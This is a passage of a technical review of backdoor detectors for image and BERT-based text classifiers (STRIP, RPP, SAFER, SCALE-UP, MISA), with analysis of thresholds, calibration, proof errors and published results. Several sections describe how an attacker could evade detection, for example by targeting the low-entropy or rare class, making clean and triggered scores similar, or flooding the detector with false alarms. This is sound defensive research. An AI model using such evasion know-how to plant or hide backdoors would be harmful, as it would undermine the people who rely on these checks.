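The main tests used $n=100$ clean calibration images and a target false-alarm rate of $\alpha=5\%$. The detector rounds $\alpha(n+1)=5.05$ up to 6, so it flags images that score at or below the sixth-lowest calibration score. This is why *RPP* bounds the false-alarm rate by $\alpha+1/(n+1)$, about 6%, rather than $\alpha$. The theorem states this bound for each fixed calibration set, but the beta distribution in its proof implies that the bound holds only on average over calibration sets. A companion theorem on the chance that a clean image clears the threshold contains a counting error, since that chance and the false-alarm rate would add up to more than 1.

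Most of the measured false-alarm rates are above 6%. The table averages the published CIFAR-10 results over ten attacks and includes STRIP for comparison. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest.

| Imbalance ratio | RPP, triggered images caught | RPP, false alarms | STRIP, triggered images caught | STRIP, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9% | 57% | 17% |
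| 2 | 91% | 11% | 51% | 20% |
| 10 | 86% | 11% | 36% | 22% |
| 100 | 71% | 13% | 24% | 21% |
| 200 | 59% | 13% | 10% | 19% |

RPP does much better than STRIP on both counts, though it also loses much of its power as the imbalance grows. In tests with patch triggers on four datasets, its false alarm rate ranged from 1.2% to 31.2%, against the same 5% target. Random variation in the choice of 100 calibration images can't explain the upper end, because the beta distribution gives a true rate above 10% for about 6% of calibration sets and practically never one near 30%.

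The calibration images and the clean training images must therefore have had different score distributions. One likely reason is that the calibration set was apparently balanced while the training set was not. When *RPP* repeated the patch-trigger tests with calibration images that had the same imbalance as the training data, the highest false-alarm rate fell from 29.6% to 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 31.2% to 4.7% on a subset of Tiny ImageNet. The paper overlooks this drop when it concludes that balancing the calibration set makes no difference. But across all ten attacks on CIFAR-10, at a ratio of 100, matching the imbalance lowered the average false-alarm rate only from 13.2% to 12.6%.

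Another possible cause is that the preliminary model was trained on the images it screens but not on the calibration images, which could give clean training images more stable predictions and lower scores. Longer training should strengthen this effect, yet on balanced data the false-alarm rate fell from 9.8% after 20 passes through the data to 4.5% after 100. The reason for the remaining excess is unclear.

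*RPP* also gives a certificate, a condition under which detection is supposed to be certain. Let $v$ be the trigger, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, $q$ the probability of the target class on the triggered image, $\bar p$ an upper bound on the probability that a noisy clean image lands in the target class, and $\zeta$ an upper bound on the triggered image's score, for which the detector uses its threshold. With $\Phi^{-1}$ as the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, the condition is

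$$\|v\|\ \ge\ \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(q-\zeta)-\Phi^{-1}(\bar p)\right)$$

Under these assumptions, the proof shows that detection requires a sufficiently large trigger, but it does not appear to show that such a trigger will be detected. It proves that the score of a triggered image is at least $q-\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar p)+\|v\|/\sigma\right)$, and a lower bound can only show that a score is too high to raise an alarm. For example, if $q$ = 0.99, $\bar p$ = 0.1, $\sigma$ = 1 and the threshold is 0.04, detection requires a trigger of length 2.93 or more. A trigger of length 2 has a score of at least 0.23, so the detector will miss it. For a trigger of length 4, the lower bound is slightly negative and does not constrain the score, which could be close to 1 if noise destroyed the trigger's effect.

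Attackers who know the method can weaken it. With smaller triggers and 10% of the data poisoned, its detection rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.7% for balanced data and 46.5% at an imbalance ratio of 200. The false alarm rates were 16% and 23%, respectively.

### SAFER: limiting the triggered inputs that get through

In *SAFER*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to control the other error for classifiers built on language models by keeping the false acceptance rate (FAR) below a target. Their formula defines FAR as the share of accepted inputs that are triggered, whereas STRIP defines it as the share of triggered inputs that the detector accepts. Suppose a batch contains 800 clean and 200 triggered inputs, and the detector accepts all the clean ones and 20 of the triggered ones. FAR is then 20/200, or 10%, by STRIP's definition and 20/820, or 2.4%, by SAFER's.

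SAFER's FAR depends heavily on how common triggered inputs are. If they make up 1% of the traffic, a detector that accepts everything has a FAR of 1% and meets a 10% target. If they make up 20%, a detector that accepts all clean inputs can meet the same target while accepting 44% of the triggered ones.

The method needs a calibration set of clean inputs, a batch of unlabelled inputs to screen, and a score. From these it estimates the probability that each input in the batch is clean. If $\rho_c$ is the density of clean scores, $\rho_{\text{mix}}$ the density of scores in the batch and $\pi$ the share of the batch that is clean, Bayes' rule gives an input with score $w$ the probability

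$$L(w)=\frac{\pi\,\rho_c(w)}{\rho_{\text{mix}}(w)}$$

SAFER estimates the two densities from the calibration set and the batch, and $\pi$ from conformal p-values. The p-values of clean inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about a tenth of them exceed 0.9. If no triggered input has a p-value that high, a batch of 1,000 with 80 p-values above 0.9 contains about 800 clean inputs.

The detector then sorts the inputs by $L$, from highest to lowest, and accepts as many as it can in that order while keeping the average of $1-L$ among accepted inputs within the target. Suppose six inputs have clean probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.20. With a 10% target, the detector accepts the first four, whose average probability of being triggered is 7%. Adding the fifth would raise it to 13.6%. The detector accepts the fourth input despite its 20% chance of being triggered because the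 target applies to the average of the accepted group.

Hu and colleagues tested this on three text datasets with four attacks. One fifth of the test inputs carried a trigger, and the target was 10%. They scored inputs with a Mahalanobis distance like the one in SCM, and with a count of how many of the network's internal activations fall in their normal range. They also paired both scores with the conformal threshold of Xian and colleagues. The table shows averages over the 12 combinations of dataset and attack for BERT, a widely used language model.

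| Detector | Triggered share of accepted inputs | Highest of the 12 | Clean inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 19.5% | 19.9% | 89% |
| Conformal threshold, distance | 17.5% | 21.0% | 94% |
| Conformal threshold, activations | 15.8% | 20.1% | 99.8% |
| SAFER, distance | 6.5% | 10.8% | 85% |
| SAFER, activations | 8.0% | 11.7% | 98% |

Accepting every input would give 20%, so STRIP achieved almost nothing here. Judging by its figures, it let through about 86% of triggered inputs and 89% of clean ones in the test with a rare-word trigger on restaurant and business reviews. SAFER slightly exceeded its target in 16 of 72 results across three language models, but never went above 11.7%. SAFER and STRIP differ in two ways, and the comparison can't separate their effects because Hu and colleagues did not run SAFER with an entropy score.

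The conformal rows use the same scores as SAFER and show that limiting false alarms does not limit misses. On news articles with a rare-word trigger, the distance score with a conformal threshold rejected about 5% of clean inputs and almost no triggered ones. SAFER, using the same score, rejected about 70% of the triggered inputs and 12% of the clean ones. This may be because the triggered inputs had distances that were in the ordinary range but clustered together. A threshold rejects only scores in the tail, whereas SAFER can reject any range of scores that is more crowded in the batch than in the clean set. SAFER can detect such a cluster only if the batch contains many triggered inputs, since one in a thousand would hardly change the density.

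The theoretical guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. Even for the smoothest densities the theorem covers, the excess over the target shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the sample sizes, with unknown constants. Halving the excess takes more than 16 times as much data, so the evidence for batches of ordinary size comes from the experiments.

SAFER's guarantee also assumes that triggered inputs never score like the most ordinary tenth of clean inputs, those with p-values above 0.9. In the tests, usually no triggered inputs broke this assumption, and at most 6.4% did. Hu and colleagues also simulated normally distributed scores with less separation. The FAR was 7.4% when the clean and triggered averages were two standard deviations apart, 11.6% at one standard deviation, and 16.6% at half a standard deviation, where only 61% of clean inputs were accepted.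 On CIFAR-10, STRIP's AUROC against the warping attack is 0.39, so triggered images tend to have higher entropy than clean ones, and many would score like the most ordinary clean images. SAFER would then overestimate how much of the batch is clean and accept too many inputs.

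## Thresholds set separately for each class

A conformal threshold can keep the overall false-alarm rate near 1%, but in the invented ten-class example, about 99 of every 100 false alarms would still come from the low-entropy class. A defender can spread the false alarms evenly across classes by setting a separate threshold for each predicted class.

The defender runs the classifier on the clean calibration inputs, groups them by predicted class, and sets a threshold for each group. The threshold can come from a fitted normal curve, a percentile or a conformal p-value. For each new input, the detector computes the entropy score, looks up the threshold for the predicted class, and raises an alarm if the score is at or below it. Finding the predicted class takes no extra computation with STRIP, because the defender already needs the classifier's prediction for the unblended image.

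Inputs are grouped by predicted class because the true class of an incoming input is unknown. This also means the calibration inputs need no labels. If the classifier predicts "cat" for a clean image of a dog, the image belongs to the cat group both when the defender sets the thresholds and when the detector applies them.

### The target class and the miss rate

In the invented example, a 1% false-alarm rate in every class requires thresholds of 0.535 bits for the nine ordinary classes and 0.167 bits for the low-entropy class, instead of the pooled threshold of 0.271 bits. Out of 10,000 clean inputs, the detector then flags about 10 from the low-entropy class and 90 from the others. If the low-entropy class grows to half of all inputs, the overall false-alarm rate stays at 1%, whereas it would rise to 4.9% with the pooled threshold.

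Whether class-wise thresholds miss more or fewer triggered inputs depends on the attacker's target class. A working trigger makes the classifier predict that class whatever the picture shows, so the detector compares every triggered input with that class's threshold. If the target is an ordinary class, class-wise thresholds catch a triggered input that scores 0.3 bits, which the pooled threshold misses. If the target is the low-entropy class, they miss a triggered input that scores 0.2 bits, which the pooled threshold catches.

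If triggered scores again have a mean of 0.3 bits and a standard deviation of 0.1, the miss rates are as follows:

| Threshold rule | Target is an ordinary class | Target is the low-entropy class |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled (0.271) | 61% | 61% |
| Class-wise (0.535 or 0.167) | 0.9% | 91% |

The average miss rate over the ten possible targets falls from 61% to about 10%. This average applies to an attacker who picks the target at random. If the attack is useful with any target, an attacker could train a similar classifier, find the class with the lowest clean scores, and target that class. An attacker who wants a stop sign to be classified as a speed limit sign can't choose the target this way.

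A defender worried about this could flag any input whose entropy falls below either the pooled threshold or the threshold for its class. In the example, the detector would then miss 61% of triggered inputs aimed at the low-entropy class instead of 91%, and still 0.9% of those aimed at other classes. The overall false-alarm rate would be 1.9%, because 9.9% of clean inputs in the low-entropy class fall below the pooled threshold. For any set of scores, the combined rule's false-alarm rate is at most twice the target.

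The target class matters much less when the trigger pushes scores nearly to zero, as the small trigger did on CIFAR-10, because almost any positive threshold catches such inputs.

None of the works discussed here applies class-wise thresholds to STRIP's entropy. The evidence for such thresholds comes from a backdoor detector that uses a different score and from detectors of unfamiliar inputs.

### Normalised scores

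A defender can get the same effect by adjusting the scores and keeping a single threshold. If clean inputs with predicted class $c$ have mean score $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, the normalised score is

$$z=\frac{s-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

Flagging every input with $z\le t$ is the same as flagging every input with $s\le\mu_c+t\sigma_c$. With $t=-2.33$, this again gives the thresholds 0.535 and 0.167.

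Class-wise percentiles and a single threshold on normalised scores agree when the classes' clean score distributions differ only in mean and spread. They can differ considerably for a low-entropy class, whose scores tend to cluster near zero. Suppose one class's scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean, and therefore a standard deviation, of 0.1 bits. The lowest possible score, zero, is then only one standard deviation below the mean. A threshold of $t=-2.33$ would be negative in bits, so the detector would never flag anything in that class, and an attacker could target it without being detected. The 1% point of the same distribution is 0.001 bits, and a threshold there would still catch triggered inputs with scores near zero.

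Normalisation can also change the AUROC, which the choice of a pooled threshold can't do. Let $T$ be the score of a random triggered input, $S_c$ the score of a random clean input from class $c$, and $w_c$ the share of clean inputs in that class. Without normalisation, the AUROC is

$$\sum_c w_c\,P(T<S_c)$$

If all classes' score distributions have the same shape, the AUROC for an attack on class $c$ after normalisation is $P(T<S_c)$. In the example, normalisation raises the AUROC from 0.975 to 0.999 for an ordinary target class and lowers it to 0.76 for the low-entropy one. If triggered scores have the same distribution for every target, the average AUROC over targets, weighted by class frequency, remains exactly 0.975.

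A study that averages AUROC over several random targets could therefore find almost no benefit from normalisation, even when normalisation greatly reduces misses at a low false-alarm rate. In the example, average misses at a 1% false-alarm rate fall by a factor of six, while average AUROC doesn't change.

### SCALE-UP's adjustment for each class

SCALE-UP, the detector that counts unchanged labels, applies such an adjustment to a backdoor score. It multiplies all pixel values of an image by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 in turn and cuts off anything above the maximum brightness. If $C(x)$ is the predicted class of image $x$ and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of multipliers, the scaled prediction consistency, or SPC, is

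$$\mathrm{SPC}(x)=\frac{\#\{n\in\mathcal{S}:C(n\cdot x)=C(x)\}}{|\mathcal{S}|}$$

An image that keeps its label when its pixel values are multiplied by 3 or 5, but not by 7, 9 or 11, has an SPC of 0.4. A high SPC is suspicious because a trigger should keep forcing the target class as the image brightens.

Guo and colleagues say that differences in clean SPC between classes are a cause of false alarms, but they do not explain why the classes differ. One possible reason is that multiplying pixel values by a large factor turns many images almost entirely white. Even a factor of 3 makes every pixel above a third of the maximum fully bright. If the network classifies blank white images as "airplane", for instance, bright pictures of airplanes would keep their label even without a trigger.

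The basic version of SCALE-UP needs no clean data. The adjusted version uses clean images, 100 per class in the main tests, to estimate the mean and standard deviation of SPC in each class. It then corrects a new image's SPC according to its predicted class. The table lists AUROC for six attacks, first without and then with the adjustment. ResNet and VGG-19 are convolutional network designs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet | Tiny ImageNet, VGG-19 |
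|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 0.971; 0.971 | 0.936; 0.947 | 0.936; 0.936 |
| Label-Consistent (poisons only images of the target class) | 0.947; 0.954 | 0.904; 0.911 | 0.846; 0.851 |
| PhysicalBA (patch that varies in place and look) | 0.969; 0.970 | 0.939; 0.939 | 0.907; 0.907 |
| TUAP (faint pattern over the image) | 0.816; 0.830 | 0.763; 0.763 | 0.858; 0.888 |
| WaNet (slight warp) | 0.918; 0.925 | 0.943; 0.946 | 0.893; 0.904 |
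| ISSBA (different trigger for each image) | 0.945; 0.945 | 0.948; 0.949 | 0.767; 0.836 |
| Average | 0.928; 0.933 | 0.905; 0.909 | 0.868; 0.887 |

The adjustment never lowered the AUROC, but it raised the average by only 0.004 to 0.019. Replacing entropy with SPC made far more difference, since STRIP averaged 0.758 on the same CIFAR-10 attacks. The small gain doesn't show that class differences are harmless, because Guo and colleagues chose the target classes at random, and the calculation above predicts a small average change for random targets. They do not report misses at a fixed low false-alarm rate, where the adjustment should help more.

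In another test, they planted BadNets backdoors on CIFAR-10 with several target classes at once, up to all ten. The adjusted version still did better than the basic one, although the calculation implies they should tie when every class is a target. This may be because triggered images also had higher SPC values in the classes where clean images did, or because the distribution of clean values had a different shape in different classes.

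The comparison may also not be like for like. In the appendix, Guo and colleagues say they trained the networks for the adjusted version differently, adding poisoned samples for classes other than the target so that the networks would respond to noisy images as clean networks do. Yet six of the 18 pairs in the table agree to three decimal places, which would be unlikely if the networks differed.

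#### The printed formula

The formula in the paper does not standardise the score. Instead of $(\mathrm{SPC}-\mu_c)/\sigma_c$, it has

$$\mathrm{SPC}(x)-\frac{\mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

Guo and colleagues add that they automatically bring the two terms to the same level, but they don't specify how. The printed formula still sets a separate threshold for each class, because comparing its result with a constant $T$ is the same as comparing SPC with $T+\mu_c/\sigma_c$. However, it gives a lower threshold to a class whose clean values vary more, when that class needs a higher one to keep the same false-alarm rate.

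The printed formula can also give an ordinary image the same score as a suspicious one. For example, one class might have a mean SPC of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and another a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05. An image with an SPC of 1 is one standard deviation above the mean in the first class, which is ordinary, but 16 standard deviations above the mean in the second. Both images get the same score because $\mu_c/\sigma_c=4$ in both classes. Multiplying the ratio by a constant to balance the terms would still leave the scores equal.

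This may be a misprint. The paper's formula for the standard deviation also mistakenly subtracts the mean SPC from the image itself instead of from the image's SPC. The instructions that Guo and colleagues publish with their code cover extracting SPC values and rerunning the test on WaNet, but not the normalisation, so they don't show which formula produced the results.

#### Limits of the score

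With five multipliers, SPC can take only six values. If 3% of the clean images in a class keep their label on all five copies, they have an SPC of 1, and any threshold that flags triggered images with that score also flags them. A defender who allows at most 1% false alarms in every class can flag nothing in that class, so an attacker who targets it goes undetected. Normalisation doesn't help, because it doesn't change the order of scores within a class. Entropy is continuous and rarely produces such ties.

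Guo and colleagues report that SCALE-UP may fail on simple tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits and traffic signs. They suspect that the network fits clean images in these tasks so closely that its predictions on them, like those on poisoned images, stay the same when pixel values are multiplied. If this happens in every class, setting a separate threshold for each class can't restore detection.

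Triggered images can also lose their high consistency. *IBD-PSC* (2024) points out that multiplying pixel values can leave large blank areas that hide the trigger, so the prediction changes and the image is classified as clean. The paper's detector instead enlarges parameters in the network's batch normalisation layers, which, unlike pixel values, have no upper limit. It then checks whether the confidence of the prediction stays stable.

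### Uneven false alarms among familiar inputs

The most direct comparison between a single threshold and separate thresholds for each class comes from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs, not triggers. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) used seven pretrained classifiers and up to 19 collections of unfamiliar pictures, such as cartoons, fruit and textures. Its detectors flag inputs with low confidence, while entropy-based backdoor detectors flag those with high confidence, but a single threshold has the same weakness in both cases.

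They set thresholds to flag 5% of familiar inputs. The table gives the results for a detector that measures confidence by the largest logit. The third column shows the lowest and highest false-alarm rates across classes when they all share one threshold.

| Training data and network | Classes | False alarms by class, one threshold | Unfamiliar inputs accepted, one threshold | Unfamiliar inputs accepted, class-wise |
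|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 10 | 2.5% to 8.8% | 39% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 10 | 1.7% to 11.1% | 39% | 39% |
| House numbers (SVHN), WideResNet | 10 | 3.3% to 9.0% | 8% | 8% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB), AlexNet | 43 | 0% to 24.1% | 33% | 35% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 100 | 0% to 16.2% | 73% | 71% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 100 | 0% to 17.5% | 72% | 69% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 1,000 | 0% to 27.1% | 57% | 65% |

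A detector with an overall false-alarm rate of 5% can evidently flag a quarter of one class and none of another. Other scores were even more uneven across classes. On traffic signs, a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around familiar inputs, flagged 99.2% of one class.

With class-wise thresholds, the false-alarm rate on the CIFAR-10 networks was between 5.0% and 5.1% in every class. This range looks too narrow for thresholds tested on new data. The CIFAR-10 test set has about 1,000 images per class, so chance alone should spread the measured rates with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, but the published standard deviation is 0.03. Guarrera and colleagues probably set the thresholds on the same images they tested them on, which would put each class's rate at about 5% by construction. The uneven rates under a single pooled threshold are still real,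 because a pooled threshold doesn't fix the rate for each class.

#### Changes in class frequencies

Guarrera and colleagues also simulated label shift, in which the class frequencies change but the inputs within each class do not. For one CIFAR-10 network, they drew 100,000 random pairs of class frequencies, one for calibration and one for use, and each time set a single threshold for 5% false alarms. The false-alarm rate in use varied more as the two sets of frequencies moved further apart. They describe a typical deviation as small, about one percentage point. The overall rate is a weighted average of the class rates, so with a fixed threshold it must stay between 2.5% and 8.8% on that network. On the traffic-sign network, it could fall anywhere from 0% to 24%.

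They then copied test images of each class between one and ten times at random, and repeated this 1,000 times. Class-wise thresholds kept every class near 5%. Like the earlier result, this partly follows from the setup, since copying an image doesn't change its score.

An attacker could exploit a single threshold by sending many harmless inputs from the class that triggers the most false alarms. Guarrera and colleagues warn that this would flood the detector's owner with false alarms and make real attacks harder to detect.

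Class-wise thresholds protect fully against label shift only if the classifier makes no mistakes. Suppose that cats and dogs are equally common and the classifier mistakes 5% of each for the other. Then 5% of the inputs classified as cats are dogs. If dogs become ten times as common as cats and the error rates stay the same, this share rises to 34%. The cat threshold could then produce too many or too few false alarms, depending on the entropy of the misclassified dogs. Misclassified inputs often have high entropy, so a STRIP detector would probably usually raise fewer false alarms.

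#### Effects on detection

For most of the networks in the table, class-wise thresholds changed the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted by three percentage points or less. Guarrera and colleagues call the results similar and consider the small loss worth accepting. This is reasonable for the smaller classifiers, but on ImageNet class-wise thresholds raised the share accepted from 57% to 65%. With other scores on traffic signs, the changes were larger. The share accepted rose from 49% to 61% for a detector that measures distance to nearby training examples, and fell from 83% to 66% for the support vector machine.

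The direction of the effect depends on which class the network assigns to unfamiliar inputs. In an experiment by Guarrera and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-100 assigned most images of house numbers to a single class, so the number detected depended largely on that class's threshold. A successful backdoor sends almost all triggered inputs to the target class, so the number detected depends almost entirely on the target class's threshold.

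Guarrera and colleagues also shifted the single threshold at random and found that it often performed worse than the class-wise ones. They didn't shift the class-wise thresholds, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair, because thresholds estimated from a few inputs per class would also be inaccurate.

### Clean data for every class

A 1% conformal threshold requires at least 99 clean inputs. When each predicted class has its own threshold, every class needs that many, for a total of 990 for CIFAR-10, 4,257 for the 43 traffic signs and 99,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A 5% threshold requires at least 19 per class, or 817 for the traffic signs.

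These minimums assume a calibration set with groups of equal size. If the defender collects inputs from ordinary traffic and the classifier predicts some class once in 200 inputs, the defender needs about 19,800 inputs to get 99 from that class.

Thresholds set from the minimum of 99 inputs per class would also be imprecise. About one in seven would give a false-alarm rate above 2%, which is twice what the defender intended. With 43 traffic signs, that would affect about six classes, and the defender wouldn't know which ones.

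The detector never flags anything in a class whose group has fewer than 99 inputs. An attacker could target a rare class for this reason alone. Guarrera and colleagues name rare classes as a limitation of their method and leave the problem to future work. The defender could use the pooled threshold for such a class, but the class's false-alarm rate might then be anywhere from zero to very high, depending on how its clean inputs score.

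Normalisation needs less data because a mean and a standard deviation are easier to estimate than an extreme percentile. The defender can estimate both from perhaps 20 clean inputs per class, normalise the scores of further clean inputs, and take a single percentile across all classes. The further inputs should be separate from the first 20, whose scores were used to compute the mean and standard deviation and therefore fit them slightly better than new scores would.

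A threshold estimated from twenty inputs still has considerable error. If a class has normally distributed scores, its estimated 1% threshold will typically be off by about 0.44 standard deviations, and its true false-alarm rate could easily be 0.3% or 3%. In Guo and colleagues' tests on Tiny ImageNet, SCALE-UP's performance improved with more clean images per class and peaked at about 100. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so this requires about 20,000 clean images, far more than the modest set STRIP assumes.

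### Grouping similar classes

The same shortage of examples per class arises in conformal prediction, which usually aims to produce a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A single threshold for all classes achieves this on average but may fail for particular classes, while separate thresholds require many examples of each class. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) proposes grouping classes with similar score distributions and setting one threshold for each group.

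The method guarantees the chosen probability for every class in a group if the scores of those classes are exchangeable, for example because they have the same distribution. It does not guarantee this for classes it leaves ungrouped. Conformal prediction groups calibration examples by their correct labels. A backdoor detector would have to group them by predicted class, but the argument about exchangeable scores still applies.

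In the invented example, the natural grouping puts the nine ordinary classes together and leaves the low-entropy class by itself. The nine classes then need 99 clean inputs in total instead of 891. The low-entropy class still needs 99, so grouping saves nothing for the class that most needs a separate threshold. A defender with 43 traffic-sign classes in four groups would need at least 396 clean inputs to set one threshold per group, compared with 4,257 to set one per class.

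Grouping also takes data, because the defender first has to learn which classes are similar. Ten clean scores per class would be enough to notice that one class averages 0.4 bits and the others 1.0, since the mean of ten ordinary scores has a standard error of only about 0.06. Smaller differences would go unnoticed, but they do less harm. If two equally common classes with means of 0.9 and 1.0 and standard deviations of 0.2 share a threshold set for 1% false alarms overall, their false alarm rates are about 1.6% and 0.4%.

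*A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) compares grouping by score distribution with grouping by a known hierarchy of classes. It favors score distributions for conformal prediction but finds that a hierarchy gives more insight into the process behind the data. It notes that a lack of data remains an important practical problem for these methods.

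A hierarchy could help a backdoor detector with rare classes, because the defender can assign these classes to groups without any clean scores. A rare speed limit sign could share a threshold with the common ones. This assumes that signs with a similar design have similar entropy under blending, and the defender would need clean examples of the rare sign to check that assumption. If the rare sign had lower entropy than the rest of its group, most of the group's false alarms could come from clean images of that sign.

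## When no threshold separates clean from triggered inputs

Pooled, class-wise and grouped thresholds all use the same entropy scores but place the cutoff differently. Moving the cutoff is enough if the clean and triggered scores are separate, as they were in the CIFAR-10 test with the small trigger, so a better-placed threshold would have avoided the false alarm on the photograph that scored 0.029 bits. If the scores overlap heavily, no threshold keeps both false alarms and missed triggers low, and the defender needs a different score.

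The entropies of clean and triggered inputs can overlap because the model makes confident predictions on some clean inputs, or because blending breaks the trigger and leaves some triggered inputs with high entropy. Most published cases involve triggered inputs with high entropy, so they are only indirect evidence about clean inputs with confident predictions.

### What the AUROC rules out

An AUROC near 0.5 usually means no pooled threshold is useful. If a lower score is always stronger evidence of a trigger, a detector with an AUROC of 0.5 catches 1% of triggered inputs at a 1% false-alarm rate, which is no better than flagging inputs at random.

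The exception is a trigger that works very well on some inputs and not at all on others. Raising the threshold never lowers the share of triggered inputs caught, so the area under the curve is at least $1-\alpha$ times the share caught at a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$. Therefore

$$\text{share caught}\le\frac{\text{AUROC}}{1-\alpha}$$

A detector with an AUROC of 0.475 could in principle still catch 48% of triggered inputs while wrongly flagging only 1% of clean ones. For that to happen, nearly half of the triggered inputs would have to score below almost every clean input, and the rest would have to score above all of them.

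Class-wise thresholds can work even when the pooled AUROC is 0.5. Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes, and clean scores average 0.4 bits in each of five classes and 1.2 bits in each of the other five. Triggered inputs average 0.8 bits, and every distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits. The AUROC is exactly 0.5 because triggered inputs score above nearly all clean inputs from half of the classes and below nearly all from the other half. A pooled threshold for 1% false alarms is about 0.19 bits and catches almost no triggered inputs. If the target class averages 1.2 bits, its own 1% threshold is 0.97 bits and catches about 95% of them, but if it averages 0.4 bits, its own threshold also catches almost none.

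### Triggers that do not survive blending

In 2021, Kiourti and colleagues tested STRIP on more than 400 backdoored classifiers, with triggers ranging from small squares to Instagram filters. For classifiers with a single fixed trigger, STRIP's 1% setting caught on average 88% of triggered inputs on CIFAR-10, 72% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), 50% on MNIST and 26% on traffic signs. The standard deviation between traffic-sign classifiers was 37 percentage points, so STRIP must have worked well on some and failed almost completely on others.

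Part of STRIP's failure on traffic signs may come from a threshold that was set too low. The setting allowed 1% false alarms, but STRIP flagged practically no clean signs, so the threshold could have been higher. A higher threshold would not have helped on every classifier, though. Kiourti and colleagues show traffic-sign, Fashion-MNIST and MNIST classifiers whose clean and triggered entropies overlap heavily. They also plot the share of triggered inputs caught against the false-alarm rate over all their MNIST and all their traffic-sign classifiers, and conclude that no better threshold exists. Because this plot combines many classifiers, it can't rule out a good threshold for a particular one. The entropy distributions for single classifiers are more direct evidence, although they were chosen to illustrate the overlap.

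Clean and triggered scores can overlap because blending a triggered image with a clean one sometimes stops the trigger from working. In one example, a grey pattern at the top of a digit should make the network predict 0, but the network gives the blends other labels. In another, the overlay is white where the trigger sits, so the trigger fades and the network recognises the overlaid traffic sign. The network assigns another blend to a class that is neither the target nor the class of either image. A change of label alone doesn't raise STRIP's mean entropy, so the networks with overlapping scores must also have been less certain about many of these blends.

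Guo and colleagues compared attacks in 2023 and found a similar split. The table shows STRIP's AUROC in their tests, where every attack succeeded at least 98% of the time.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 0.989 | 0.959 |
| PhysicalBA (patch that varies in place and look) | 0.971 | 0.959 |
| Label-Consistent (poisons only images of the target class) | 0.941 | 0.939 |
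| TUAP (faint pattern over the image) | 0.671 | 0.638 |
| ISSBA (different trigger for each image) | 0.498 | 0.471 |
| WaNet (slight warp) | 0.475 | 0.501 |

STRIP separates patch-triggered images from clean ones almost perfectly, but against ISSBA and WaNet it does no better than chance. Guo and colleagues attribute such failures to hidden assumptions about the trigger, for example that it is the same for every image. This explanation fits ISSBA. Its trigger depends on the image, so a blend with another image may not contain the pattern the network has learned to respond to. WaNet warps the image instead of adding anything to it, and overlaying an unwarped image probably obscures the warping.

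Scaled prediction consistency had an AUROC above 0.9 against both attacks on CIFAR-10, so the fault lies in the entropy score rather than in the images. Class-wise entropy thresholds might also have caught some of the triggered images, but the published AUROC values aren't broken down by predicted class. An attacker who controls training can also make the model give clean and triggered inputs similar scores.

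### Networks that are unsure about everything

The entropies can also overlap when a network is unsure about both clean and triggered inputs. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested STRIP on a classifier of land birds and water birds. Most of the training pictures show each kind of bird on its usual background, and only 1.2% show water birds on land. Ordinary training tends to produce low accuracy on such rare groups, so the researchers used a method called Just Train Twice. They trained one network, then trained a second with the pictures the first got wrong repeated 100 times.

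They varied STRIP's threshold and measured what share of each group of images it flagged. No threshold caught the triggered images without also catching clean ones. They believe the strong regularisation the method needs (a penalty on large weights) contributed to this by keeping the network's outputs from becoming very confident. Entropy would then be high for all images, which is the opposite of the problem with confident clean inputs, whose entropy is low.

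A weak backdoor could also explain the result. The trigger caused errors on only about 20% of the images that this network otherwise classified correctly. If that 20% scored below every clean image and the other 80% scored like clean images, the AUROC would be only 0.6, even though the detector could catch every successful attack. Repeating the test with only the successful attacks would show how much of the overlap comes from the regularisation.

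Recalibrating the network would do little to remove the overlap. With two classes, a prediction's entropy depends only on the gap between the two logits. Dividing all logits by a constant changes every entropy but keeps single predictions in the same order by entropy, so only the order of averages over many blends can change.

### Testing an extracted trigger on clean images

The entropy of the averaged prediction, the RPP score and scaled prediction consistency all measure how a classifier responds to disturbed copies of the whole input. MISA, the detector that Kiourti and colleagues propose, instead looks for the part of the input responsible for the prediction and tests whether that part has the same effect elsewhere. It works as follows:

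1. An attribution method gives each pixel a number for its contribution to the predicted class.
2. A one-class support vector machine, trained on such maps for clean images, decides whether the map looks unusual. If it doesn't, MISA accepts the input at this layer.
3. If the map looks unusual, MISA extracts the pixels whose attribution is more than two standard deviations above the map's mean. These are the candidate trigger.
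4. It inserts the candidate into 100 clean images that the network doesn't already assign to the predicted class.
5. It flags the input if at least half of these images switch to that class.

If the input passes at the pixel level, MISA repeats the procedure on the features inside the network, layer by layer, and flags the input if any layer fails. This is necessary to detect triggers that aren't confined to one part of the image. Checking only the pixels detected 0.3% of images with an Instagram filter, while checking the internal layers detected 94%.

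The support vector machine is deliberately oversensitive and flags about 70% of clean inputs. The test on other images removes most of these false alarms, as the averages over all the backdoored classifiers show:

| Data | False alarms before the test on other images | False alarms after it | Triggered inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 71.5% | 0.5% | 91.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70.9% | 27.1% | 97.7% |
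| CIFAR-10 | 70.3% | 15.0% | 98.7% |
| GTSRB | 71.1% | 18.8% | 99.4% |

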